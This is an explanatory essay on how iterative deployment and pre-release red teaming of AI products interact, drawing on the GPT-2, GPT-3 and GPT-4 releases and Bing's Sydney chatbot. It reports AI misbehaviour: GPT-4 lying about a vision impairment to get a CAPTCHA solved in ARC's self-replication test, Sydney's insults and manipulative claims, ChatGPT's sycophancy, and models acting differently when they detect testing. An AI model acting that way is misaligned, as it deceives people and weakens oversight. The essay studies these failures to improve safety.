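# Iterative deployment and pre-release red teaming of AI products: conflict or reinforcement

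## What red teaming and iterative deployment are, and how they could clash or help each other

Iterative deployment means releasing AI systems in steps and using what the developer learns at each step to change the system, its safeguards or the next release. Pre-release red teaming means having staff, hired experts or automated attackers deliberately try to make a model fail before users receive it. The large AI companies do both. People disagree about how well the two go together, though both sides could be right about the same company at the same time. Critics suspect that a company which expects to learn from its users will spend less on attacking its own product beforehand, or will give less attention to what the attackers find. Defenders reply that testers and users run into different flaws, and that experience from use improves the next round of tests.

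*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red team" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. American planners gave the red role to the Soviet Union during the Cold War, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency began using red teams to look for weaknesses in classified computer systems. The term has a looser meaning in AI. Researchers, officials and company representatives at a December 2024 meeting held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) acknowledged that the field had no best practices for red teaming. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024), a submission to the US standards agency, defines red teaming as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" for harmful capabilities, outputs or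 threats to infrastructure.

Much of red teaming is searching for jailbreaks, which are inputs or series of inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works across a whole set of forbidden requests. The safeguards include safeguard classifiers, separate models that screen inputs or outputs and block those they classify as harmful. Red teams also look for harm that starts from an innocent question.

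An evaluation, by contrast, is a repeatable test with fixed tasks and scoring. Companies also ask specialists to try a model on their own professional problems and rate how much it helps. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes this from red teaming because the specialists judge what the model can do, while a red team tries to break a particular safeguard.

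The case for iterative deployment relies on the assumption that AI progresses gradually. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* makes this assumption and concludes that lessons from the current system carry over to the next one, so deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

### The steps of a release

Companies usually release an AI product in steps: internal use, expert red teaming, evaluations, a limited release, an A/B test and general release, followed by monitoring and a rollback if something goes badly wrong. Companies overlap these steps, reorder them and sometimes leave one out.

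Internal deployment means that the developer's own staff and systems use the model, before or without public release. Employees give it real work, with real files and permissions, over hours or days, so internal use is good for finding failures that build up slowly or depend on conditions a test doesn't reproduce. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model for very long tasks revealed kinds of failure that the company's evaluations had missed, and that the company paused access as a result. But an AI company's few thousand employees are unusually technical and won't use a chatbot the way a lonely teenager or a fraudster does.

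Expert red teaming suits flaws that take skill, specialist knowledge or bad intentions to find. OpenAI's 2024 submission describes more than one round of testing. Red teamers may first get a version without safety measures, so that the developer can learn what the model is capable of, and later a version with the measures in place, which they search for gaps. Time is short in either round. *Red-teaming*, a practitioner's essay, describes the tradeoff for a tester working on cyberattacks, who could spend the whole exercise on one type of attack and leave phishing sites unexamined, or sample many types and understand none of them well. OpenAI says its expert exercises aim for breadth. CSET points out that a red team can prove that a weakness exists but can't prove that there are none.

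Evaluations are best at detecting flaws the developer already knows about. Because the tasks and scoring stay fixed, a developer can compare versions and see whether something got worse. The developer decides separately which results are reason to stop a launch. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks used for ChatGPT updates at that time. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, while the company used its measurements of deception and hallucination (confident invention of facts) mainly to track overall progress.

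In a limited release, a restricted group, such as private beta members or organisations the developer has vetted, gets access before everyone else. This lets the developer look for uses it didn't think of while the group is still small enough to watch closely. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes the time between stages as time to monitor malicious activity and research possible harms. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can also withdraw access.

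An A/B test gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of users on the old one. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Averages of these measures pick up changes in many conversations, such as answers becoming longer or more irritating. A failure that happens to one user in fifty thousand is too rare to noticeably affect the averages, and a failure that users enjoy shows up as an improvement.

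General release exposes a product to every language, every odd combination of requests, and attackers with no deadline. For major models, the developer normally publishes a system card at this point, which reports the model's safety tests. Developers still have to notice the failures that occur after release, so they monitor the product through automated screening, user complaints and sometimes a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. They can limit the damage through rollback, which means withdrawing a released version and restoring an earlier one. Rollback can also help with diagnosis, since a problem that stops when the old version returns probably came from the update. Rollback can take time; OpenAI needed around 24 hours for a full rollback of ChatGPT in April 2025.

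### How the practices could conflict

Release dates can cut into testing time. Red teaming has no natural finishing point, because there is always another attack to try, so in practice the schedule determines when it ends. If a team has forty weeks a year for red teaming, two releases get twenty weeks each, and ten releases get four each. The team also can't carry all its findings forward, because each exercise tests one version under one set of conditions, and the developer may change the model a month later. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* cites a Financial Times report that testers had six months with OpenAI's GPT-4 and only days with its later model o3.

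Frequent releases can each need less testing because each one changes less, provided the developer can tell in advance which changes are small. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that it had expected to be fairly subtle, and it listed among its lessons that there is no such thing as a "small" launch.

A promise to fix things later can also lower the standard a product must meet before release. In the economic model of *Sell First, Fix Later*, which long predates chatbots, a software vendor has a reason to release a buggier product early and repair it once the market has grown, because a patch costs about the same to write whether a thousand customers install it or ten million. *Patching the Cloud* extends the analysis to software that runs on the vendor's own servers, which is how most people use AI models. In its model, that vendor releases earlier, with more defects, and patches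 a smaller proportion of them than a vendor whose customers run the software themselves, even though it bears a larger share of the cost of defects.

These results support the critics less than they seem to. In *Sell First, Fix Later*, a monopolist still releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society, so society would gain from a somewhat lower standard for release. Whether that carries over to AI depends on whom a defect harms. A customer whose accounting program crashes can complain, claim a refund or switch to a competitor. But someone who loses savings to a scam that a chatbot helped to write may never have been a customer, and patching the chatbot afterwards doesn't recover the money.

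The remaining conflict is that users' approval can outweigh testers' warnings. Expert testers often report impressions, which tend to look like matters of taste in a launch meeting, while A/B test results from many users look like evidence. For example, OpenAI released an update in April 2025 that trial users had liked, although some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The flaw turned out to be sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. A larger trial wouldn't have helped if the company looked only at ratings, because flattery pleases people and more users would have made the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

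Of these three mechanisms, only the loss of testing time is strictly a resource problem, which more staff or better automation could ease. The other two concern how a company makes decisions. A rule that lets a tester's objection block a launch regardless of the ratings would deal with the problem of approval, and OpenAI later promised something close to that.

### How the practices could reinforce each other

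Deployment reveals threats that nobody thought to test for. Developers choose and instruct red teamers based on predictions about what might go wrong, so a wrong prediction leaves a gap in the testing, however hard the team works. After two years of selling access to its language models, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. The company could then direct its testers at the forms that did occur. CSET suggests that developers do this deliberately, by making controlled releases to small groups and telling their red teamers how those groups behave.

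Red teaming can also inform deployment. According to OpenAI's 2024 submission, red-team findings may influence which features the company releases and in what steps. A company that knows where its safeguards are weak also knows what to monitor on the first day of release.

Records of how people use a deployed model can make pre-release tests of a later one more realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, names three weaknesses of ordinary pre-release evaluations. The tests may cover too few of the ways people use a model. Testers choose prompts that are likely to cause trouble, so the failure rate on them is a poor guide to the rate in normal use. And models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave differently. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes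 and Emerging Risks* (2026) lists this last problem, called evaluation awareness, among the new difficulties for safety testing. Testing with real conversations, with identifying details removed, partly solves all three problems. The developer takes a conversation from an earlier model, stops it after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply.

This only works for a developer that has already released something similar. There are no relevant past conversations for the first model with a new ability, such as controlling a computer, so the red team has to rely more on its imagination.

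Developers can also turn known flaws into permanent tests for the next version. OpenAI says its staff use the examples that red teamers collect as "seeds" to generate more examples of the same problem. Experts then label them to make a "golden set" for testing future models. Failures found during use can become tests in the same way. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" are real user prompts that made earlier models misbehave, and in 2026 the company built evaluations from incidents it had seen during internal use. It found that models with better results on those evaluations also behaved more safely once in use. However, a collection of old failures goes out of date, because a model trained against those types of failure can pass every item and still fail in a similar way.

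Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming becomes performative unless an organisation tracks each finding, ranks it, fixes it and checks that the fix caused no new problems. Likewise, a company that collects user complaints but never turns them into tests has deployed its product without iterating on it.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Much of the disagreement about who finds what comes down to counting. Suppose a failure occurs in a fraction p of ordinary messages. A single random test message avoids it with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, n of them all avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing the failure at least once is

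1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a failure occurs once per million ordinary messages, a developer that runs 60,000 random test prompts has about a 6% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.999999^60,000). Most developers would run fewer prompts than that, since evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

A developer that runs n tests and sees no failures can still estimate an upper limit on the failure rate. The 95% upper bound is the rate p at which n tests would have a one-in-twenty chance of finding nothing, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators rely on it for side effects that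 no patient in a trial suffered. After 60,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 3/60,000, or one in 20,000. For a product that handles 100 million messages a day, that result is compatible with as many as 5,000 failures daily.

The failure in the example is fifty times rarer than that bound, but it still occurs about 100 times a day. With steady traffic, the first case would occur about 15 minutes after launch on average. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) makes the same calculation for a million queries a day and gets an average of one harmful output a day.

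Now suppose skilled attackers raise the hit rate a thousandfold, to one in a thousand. They would expect about 60 hits in 60,000 attempts.

| Who tries | Tries | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random test prompts | 60,000 | 0.06 | about 6% |
| Skilled attackers, thousandfold hit rate | 60,000 | 60 | practically certain |
| A/B test with 1% of traffic, one day | 1 million | 1 | about 63% |
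| General release, one day | 100 million | 100 | practically certain |

For this flaw, the attackers' 60,000 attempts over a few weeks are equivalent to 60 million ordinary messages, or more than fourteen hours of the product's entire traffic. But this thousandfold advantage is specific to these attackers and this flaw. If a failure depends on some harmless coincidence of wording, their skill doesn't help, and their attempts are equivalent to only 60,000 ordinary messages, which the product handles in under a minute. If the flaw lies in a subject or language the team never tries, their attempts won't find it. So we should expect red teams to find the flaws that people trigger on purpose, and mass use to reveal the ones they trigger by accident.

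Jones and colleagues similarly distinguish two reasons why tests miss failures. The test queries may differ in kind from what users send, or there may be far fewer of them. Adding more prompts of the wrong kind won't fix the first problem. To address the second, the researchers give each query i its own probability of failure, p_i, and write the risk over n queries as 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n), which reduces to the simple formula when every p_i is the same. They then use the riskiest queries in a small test to estimate the risk in a larger deployment. With 900 queries they forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true figure.

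A model's answers to the same query vary from one attempt to the next, so a query can have a small probability of failure, and a tester learns rather little from a single refusal. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to several small open models. With one answer per request, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

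The rule of three doesn't apply to a red team's results in the way it applies to random tests. If 60 of 60,000 attacks succeed, that doesn't mean one ordinary message in a thousand fails, and nobody can calculate the ordinary rate without knowing how much the attackers raised it. Angell's team solves this problem in the laboratory with importance sampling. They build a deliberately unsafe version of a model, sample answers from it, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the unsafe one. Their estimates match brute-force ones with ten to twenty times fewer samples. A human attacker's prompts have no such weights, which is why OpenAI concedes that red teaming alone can't estimate the probability of harm. Replaying real conversations does give a rate, but Williams and colleagues set their detection threshold at about 0.003% of traffic, thirty times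 the frequency of the failure in the example.

The table doesn't show one weakness of general release, which is that users may not report the failures they encounter. If one affected user in a thousand complains, 100 failures a day produce one complaint every ten days, probably among thousands of others. People who have found a jailbreak and want to keep using it won't report it. People may therefore misuse a flaw deliberately long before the developer hears of it. A red team has an advantage here because its job is to report the flaws it finds.

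These figures count failures without weighing how bad each one is. The attackers' 60 hits happen under supervision, while each of the product's 100 failures a day reaches a user. If the failure is a garbled table, the developer can learn from 100 cases a day with little harm. If it is a usable recipe for a pathogen, even the first case may do serious harm, and the developer can't take back what a user has already read. If the failure were a thousand times rarer, at one in a billion messages, it would still occur in the product about every ten days, and even the skilled attackers, with the same thousandfold advantage, would have only a 6% chance of finding it before release. Learning from use works when the developer survives its mistakes, notices them and can reverse them, and the frequency of a failure doesn't determine whether those conditions hold.

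Limited release helps here only while access stays limited. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers and planned to publish the model's weights, the files needed to run it, later. Solaiman reports that the weights leaked after 12 days. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot switch it off as it could a model it hosts, and any later improvement to the safeguards protects only the people who choose to install the new version.

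## GPT-2 and GPT-3: what the first staged releases taught, and the dispute over it

Three years before Stability AI, OpenAI faced the problem that a published model can't be taken back. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text, which could write a page or more of coherent prose. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it would publish only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and automate spam and phishing. These were predictions, since hardly anyone outside the company had used the model. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted it wasn't sure the decision was right.

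Many academics thought the fears were exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt, according to Nolan (2025) in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. The online magazine The Gradient published both an open letter asking for the full model and a defence of the company, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

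The February version had 124 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI then released versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. It first called this a "staged release" in the May update, where it described the purpose as giving people time to assess each version and the effects of its release before the next.

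Between stages, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse, assessed how easily different kinds of users could get coherent text from each model size, and estimated how soon others would build something similar. It also gave four research groups early access to the larger versions, and its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* describes what each group studied. Cornell University studied whether people believed the model's articles, and the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could recognise text from versions of the model retrained on a specialist subject.

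In one group in a Cornell study, 72% of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had picked out some of the better GPT-2 samples. OpenAI said in August that such results made it more cautious. By November, Cornell had compared GPT-2's model sizes, and readers gave the three largest credibility scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, in order of size. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, OpenAI reasoned that the last increase in size added little credibility, which made it more inclined to publish the largest model.

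Other findings were less reassuring. The Middlebury researchers retrained GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but the company had estimated in August that a detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate to be usable. OpenAI published the full model anyway. By then, withholding it achieved less, because other developers had released larger models since August and OpenAI knew of more than five groups, all of which it had spoken with, that had replicated GPT-2. The company also wanted to complete the staged release as a test case for later developers.

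OpenAI reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who downloads a model can run it in private. The company could see only what people chose to discuss or post, and it acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat. It also couldn't recall a published version, so if it had found misuse, the most it could have done was withhold the next larger one.

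The company had also chosen its own partners. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board" should decide who gets early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results, and a more varied group of testers would probably find a wider range of uses.

### GPT-3 on OpenAI's servers

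OpenAI sold access to its next model, GPT-3, through an API, an interface that lets customers' software send text to the model and get text back. It didn't publish the weights. When the private beta opened in June 2020, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for using an API: sales would pay for research, most organisations couldn't afford to run such a large model themselves, and the company could restrict or withdraw access if people misused it.

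Before a customer's application went live, OpenAI's staff asked how open-ended and risky it was, who would use it, and how the customer planned to deal with misuse. They considered an application especially risky if it let anyone generate unlimited text on any subject. They thought measures such as limiting the length of inputs and outputs made an application safer.

By March 2021, tens of thousands of developers were using GPT-3 in more than 300 applications, and it was producing 4.5 billion words a day, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*. At a hundred words an answer, that would be 45 million answers a day, so a one-in-a-million failure would have occurred about 45 times a day. GPT-3 was still in beta then, so even a limited release can be large enough to reveal rare failures if someone is checking the outputs.

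OpenAI removed the waiting list in November 2021, 17 months after the beta began. OpenAI (2021) attributed the decision to progress with safeguards: models that followed instructions better, a free content filter for developers, review of applications and monitoring for misuse. It also prohibited adult content, because its system couldn't reliably distinguish harmful cases from acceptable ones.

### What OpenAI learned from two years of use

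OpenAI published its conclusions in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022). It had built its first guidelines and detection tools around risks its research predicted, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malicious software from Codex, its model for writing code. It then caught and stopped "hundreds of actors" attempting a much wider range of misuse, including spam promoting dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

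Spam can't have been a complete surprise to OpenAI, which had listed it among the dangers of GPT-2 in 2019 and banned it from the API in 2020. The company says that it failed to foresee some kinds of misuse, and foresaw others but didn't expect them to be so common. From the second kind, it learned more about which risks to prioritize than about which risks existed. A tester could have found out in an afternoon whether GPT-3 would write an advertisement for a worthless pill, but not how many people would want it to.

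OpenAI had capped the length of GPT-3's answers because people in earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. It then let a small number of customers generate longer texts in a pilot, and found that the caps had little effect on how often people broke its rules. It came to think that short posts, which amplify misleading content written elsewhere, might be the greater danger. This is the clearest case in the account of use changing the company's view of a safeguard, and a red team couldn't easily have produced the result, because it depended on what real customers did. However, the few customers who agreed to work with OpenAI were probably less likely to misuse the model than propagandists would be, so the pilot is weak evidence about the people the caps were meant to stop.

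OpenAI also found that existing academic benchmarks often didn't reflect the misuse it was seeing. Some measured a single narrow problem, such as gender bias about occupations, and others grouped every kind of harm as "toxicity". Many used prompts in a style that customers rarely used, or multiple-choice questions, although the real risk lay in what a model wrote freely. They also missed types of output that accompanied misuse in practice, such as erotic content. In response, the company developed its own measures of toxicity and classifiers for content that broke its rules, and used them to filter the training data of later models.

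The company doesn't present any of this as a substitute for testing. Its list of methods begins with risk analysis before release, including evaluations and red teaming, and continues with small initial user bases, pilots of new uses, rate limits and reviews of past incidents. It also admits to a failure of preparation that it could have discovered without customers. It had filtered toxic material out of GPT-3's training data less aggressively than it might have, because it first thought of the model as an internal research project.

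The account's one serious weakness is that OpenAI was reporting on itself. The company gave only one count, "hundreds of actors", and didn't report how many incidents of each kind there were, how long it took to notice them or what happened to the people who received the spam. It said it was exploring ways to share statistics that year. It could also describe only the misuse it had detected. A skilled propagandist who generated a few posts a week would have been harder to catch than someone sending thousands of advertisements, so disinformation may have been more common than it looked. On the other hand, OpenAI had designed its first detection tools to look for political content, so any bias in them should have favoured the dangers the company expected.

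Jack Clark, who worked on GPT-2 at OpenAI and later joined Anthropic, similarly concluded that well-founded predictions of AI risks do come true at some point, but that forecasters have a poor record of predicting when, on what scale and how severely (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). If Clark is right, a developer who has gone two years without seeing a predicted harm still knows little about whether it will arrive later.

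### The argument from gradual progress

In its March 2025 statement, OpenAI said that it used to picture artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work a person can, as a single moment when systems go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, developers can only practise for the moment, by treating present systems with more caution than their power seems to warrant. OpenAI said it had treated GPT-2 this way. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so it claims that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

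Miles Brundage, who helped decide how OpenAI released GPT-2 and later headed its policy research, disputed this account. In posts that Nolan quotes, Brundage wrote that the release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. He said none of this rested on a belief that AGI would arrive suddenly.

The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage, who helped write them. OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps from May onwards, and in August it said that findings from a partner, or misuse of the version it had just published, could still change its plans. But the February announcement contained no schedule for the larger versions, only a promise to discuss the strategy again in six months. As for motives, OpenAI wrote in February about deceptive and abusive text at scale and expected such concerns to grow over time,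 which sounds more like gradual progress than a sudden leap. Some evidence also supports the company's later account. In 2019 Clark told MIT Technology Review that if the field succeeded in building AGI, it would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was generating them. That sounds like practising for AGI, although a company can also practise for something it expects to arrive gradually.

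This history matters because the second part of Brundage's objection is about the burden of proof. If the GPT-2 decision counts as a mistake based on an outdated theory, the next person who urges caution has to show that they aren't repeating it. Brundage thought OpenAI was setting up a standard under which people need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before the company will act, and "otherwise, just keep shipping". OpenAI's statement contains no such rule, and the company says elsewhere in it that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise. Still, the statement describes the caution over GPT-2 as "outsized", a judgment much easier to make in 2025 than in February 2019.

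A month later OpenAI gave critics a more concrete example when it said it would stop testing models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people on a large scale (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). It would rely instead on monitoring after release and on its terms of service, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying. One safety researcher outside the company defended the change on the grounds that persuasion is vaguer than help with weapons or cyberattacks and hard to evaluate before release. The GPT-3 experience gives that defence some support, since political disinformation hadn't dominated the misuse that OpenAI caught. But Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, pointed out that a persuasive model may be dangerous to children or to people who know little about AI. Monitoring for violations would miss that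 harm if nobody broke the terms of service.

### What the argument depends on

OpenAI's conclusion requires more than gradual progress. If progress is gradual, developers can learn about the next system from the current one, but a red team can do this before the current system is released. The case for deployment also requires that developers learn things from people's use of a system that they can't learn from testing. The GPT-3 account is good evidence that they do, at least for misuse that is common and fairly mild.

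The argument also requires successive releases to resemble each other, which depends partly on the developer's schedule. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when developers release often and change little each time, and doubted that OpenAI's systems would always differ so little. Suppose some ability doubles every four months. Users face a doubling with each release if a company releases every four months, but an eightfold increase if it releases once a year, though the underlying progress is equally smooth. More frequent releases keep the steps small, which makes learning from use more reliable, but they also leave the red team less time to test each model.

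In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, disputes the premise of continuity. Mowshowitz accepts that there will be no instant transition to AGI but expects "phase changes", points at which existing precautions stop working or no longer fit the threat. GPT-3, GPT-4 and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 are plausible past examples. In the worst case, a model would defeat its safeguards and also be far more dangerous without them. Mowshowitz thinks the two are likely to coincide because greater ability causes both. After such a change, the old safety record is nearly useless. If a model knows too little biology to help a terrorist, a hundred million harmless conversations with it don't establish any upper limit on how often a more knowledgeable successor will help one.

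None of the jumps on that list led to a catastrophe, so a sudden gain in ability doesn't have to end badly. But the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 shows how poorly lessons from one model can apply to the next. OpenAI studied disinformation in 2019 and prepared GPT-3's defences against it, but other threats turned out to be more prominent. OpenAI could answer that it learned about GPT-2 largely from researchers and about GPT-3 from watching real use, which is more informative. Both readings fit the record, and two models aren't enough to decide between them.

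Even smooth progress can produce harm rather suddenly. Suppose a dangerous procedure has ten steps and fails if any of them is wrong. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of completing the procedure is p^10. As p rises from 0.7 to 0.8 to 0.9, that chance goes from about 3% to 11% to 35%. A company that watched the first model in use might see almost no successful misuse and conclude that its safeguards were adequate, though they would not be badly needed until two releases later.

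Even if the continuity premise is true, it also doesn't help much with irreversible harms, where the first case can already be a disaster. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, complained to Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the public to dangerous abilities before the developer has dealt with them. Mowshowitz adds that it would be strange to respond to great uncertainty about a model's safety by deploying it, especially if nobody could undo the deployment.

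Mowshowitz nevertheless supports iterative deployment for present models, with proper precautions. He defends the handling of GPT-2 by arguing that OpenAI tested whether the model was dangerous while the company could still turn it off. That argument fits GPT-3 much better, since OpenAI couldn't turn off any version of GPT-2 that it had published. Mowshowitz thinks iterative deployment is worthwhile only if the developer uses it partly to work out when to stop.

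OpenAI accepts some of this. In the 2025 statement it calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones, a more modest claim than its slogan about deployment suggests. It also says that a future model's risks may become unacceptable even relative to its benefits. In that case it would probably test the model in secure settings, and it might limit access to trusted users, deploy it only in constrained environments, or release tools the AI had developed but not the AI itself. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written in an earlier essay, quoted in *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, that the company would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted. In July 2026, after a pause in the internal use of one model, OpenAI again argued for combining tests before release with limited, monitored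 use.

Neither the statement nor the passage from Altman's essay specifies what evidence would show that the balance had shifted. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, does set thresholds, but the company loosened them in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn report that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model with more than a "medium" risk. Under the new version, it would consider releasing a "high risk" model once it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. OpenAI also wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

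## From GPT-4 to o3: how faster releases cut testing time

A threshold for stopping a release is of little use unless testers have time to check whether a model crosses it. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and came out in mid-March 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the company spent six months of that period on safety research, risk assessment and changes to the model. Two years later, testers reportedly had days to assess OpenAI's newest models.

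### Six months with GPT-4

OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts in fields such as chemistry, nuclear risks, cybersecurity, disinformation, law and healthcare to test GPT-4 before and during the work on its safety measures. Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of them for *OpenAI's red team* in the Financial Times and learned that each had spent 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months, mostly for about $100 an hour. For a group of 50, that comes to 500 to 2,000 hours, or at most about one person's working year. OpenAI's own staff also tested the model.

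In that time, the experts working on weapons compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines and found that it shortened their research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. But its answers were often too vague to use, and the longer ones were more likely to contain mistakes. Cybersecurity specialists found it poor at turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks but good at drafting phishing emails when they supplied background on the target.

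Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, told Murgia that GPT-4 had suggested an entirely new nerve agent and, with extra tools attached, had found somewhere to make it. OpenAI, however, reports that red teamers couldn't get the model to engineer new biochemical substances. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless engineering a substance means much more than suggesting one.

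The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers and acquire resources without human help. In one exercise, the model got a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by claiming to have a vision impairment. ARC concluded that the versions it tested were ineffective at the overall task. But ARC couldn't retrain the model for the task and didn't have access to the version OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and sometimes solved problems better. OpenAI acknowledged that ARC would have to test the final version before anyone could judge it reliably.

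OpenAI used the findings to retrain the model. During retraining, a GPT-4 classifier checked answers against a written set of rules, and OpenAI rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Most of the prompts came from people using OpenAI's products, with their consent, and red teamers wrote others. To reduce hallucination, OpenAI also trained the model with ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false. Users of the older products therefore supplied much of the material for fixing GPT-4 before its release, which is the kind of reinforcement that defenders of iterative deployment describe.

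OpenAI reports that GPT-4 complied with requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. On a standard test made of web snippets, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. Because these figures compare two different models, we can't tell from them how much of the improvement came from the red team.

The testers' own experience is more direct evidence. Paul Röttger, who specialised in harmful content, told Smith (2023), in *'The risk surface is massive'*, that he would report a harmful answer, retry the prompt after OpenAI had dealt with it, and get a refusal. This shows that OpenAI fixed the prompts he reported, though not necessarily similar ones. The company conceded that its training hadn't fully solved the problem of jailbreaks.

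The experts were also less varied than the eventual users. Most had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and Boru Gollo, a Nairobi lawyer, was the only African tester. OpenAI had designed and tested its safety measures mostly in English. Roya Pakzad, who tested GPT-4 in English and Farsi, found that it invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi.

### Bing's early start

On 7 February 2023, before this work was finished, Microsoft announced a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, and offered it to people on a waiting list. When OpenAI released GPT-4 five weeks later, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been running an early version of it from the start, as Fortune (2023) reported. The release was nominally limited, but Microsoft's *The new Bing preview experience arrives on Bing and Edge Mobile apps* reported that more than a million people in 169 countries were admitted in the first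 two weeks.

Problems with the chatbot appeared within days. WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (2023) reports that it insulted the appearance of Matt O'Brien, an Associated Press reporter, and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. It told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that he didn't really love his wife. Roose said he couldn't sleep that night.

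Microsoft's post about the first week, *The new Bing & Edge*, traced the problem to conversations of 15 or more questions. The company thought the model lost track of which question it was answering and sometimes picked up the user's tone. Microsoft then limited users to five messages per conversation and 50 a day, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses* (2023). The response was quick, but it also prevented harmless long conversations.

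Microsoft's executives presented the episode as an argument for learning from use. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That seems doubtful, since fifteen questions take well under an hour and a rude or sentimental tester could have tried several such conversations in a day. A corporate vice president, Yusuf Mehdi, came closer to the real explanation when he told NPR that Microsoft hadn't expected people to talk to the chatbot for hours about personal matters. So the company had failed to imagine how people would use its product, and it learned this from watching them use it.

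*'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) describes a report of the flaw from before the launch. In November 2022, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, posted on Microsoft's support forum about a rude Microsoft chatbot called Sydney. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen. Mollman couldn't confirm that the replies were authentic, but they closely resemble what reporters saw in February. Microsoft said that it had been testing a chat feature called Sydney, based on earlier models, in India since late 2020, and that the tests had informed its work on Bing. If so, that work still didn't fix this flaw before the launch.

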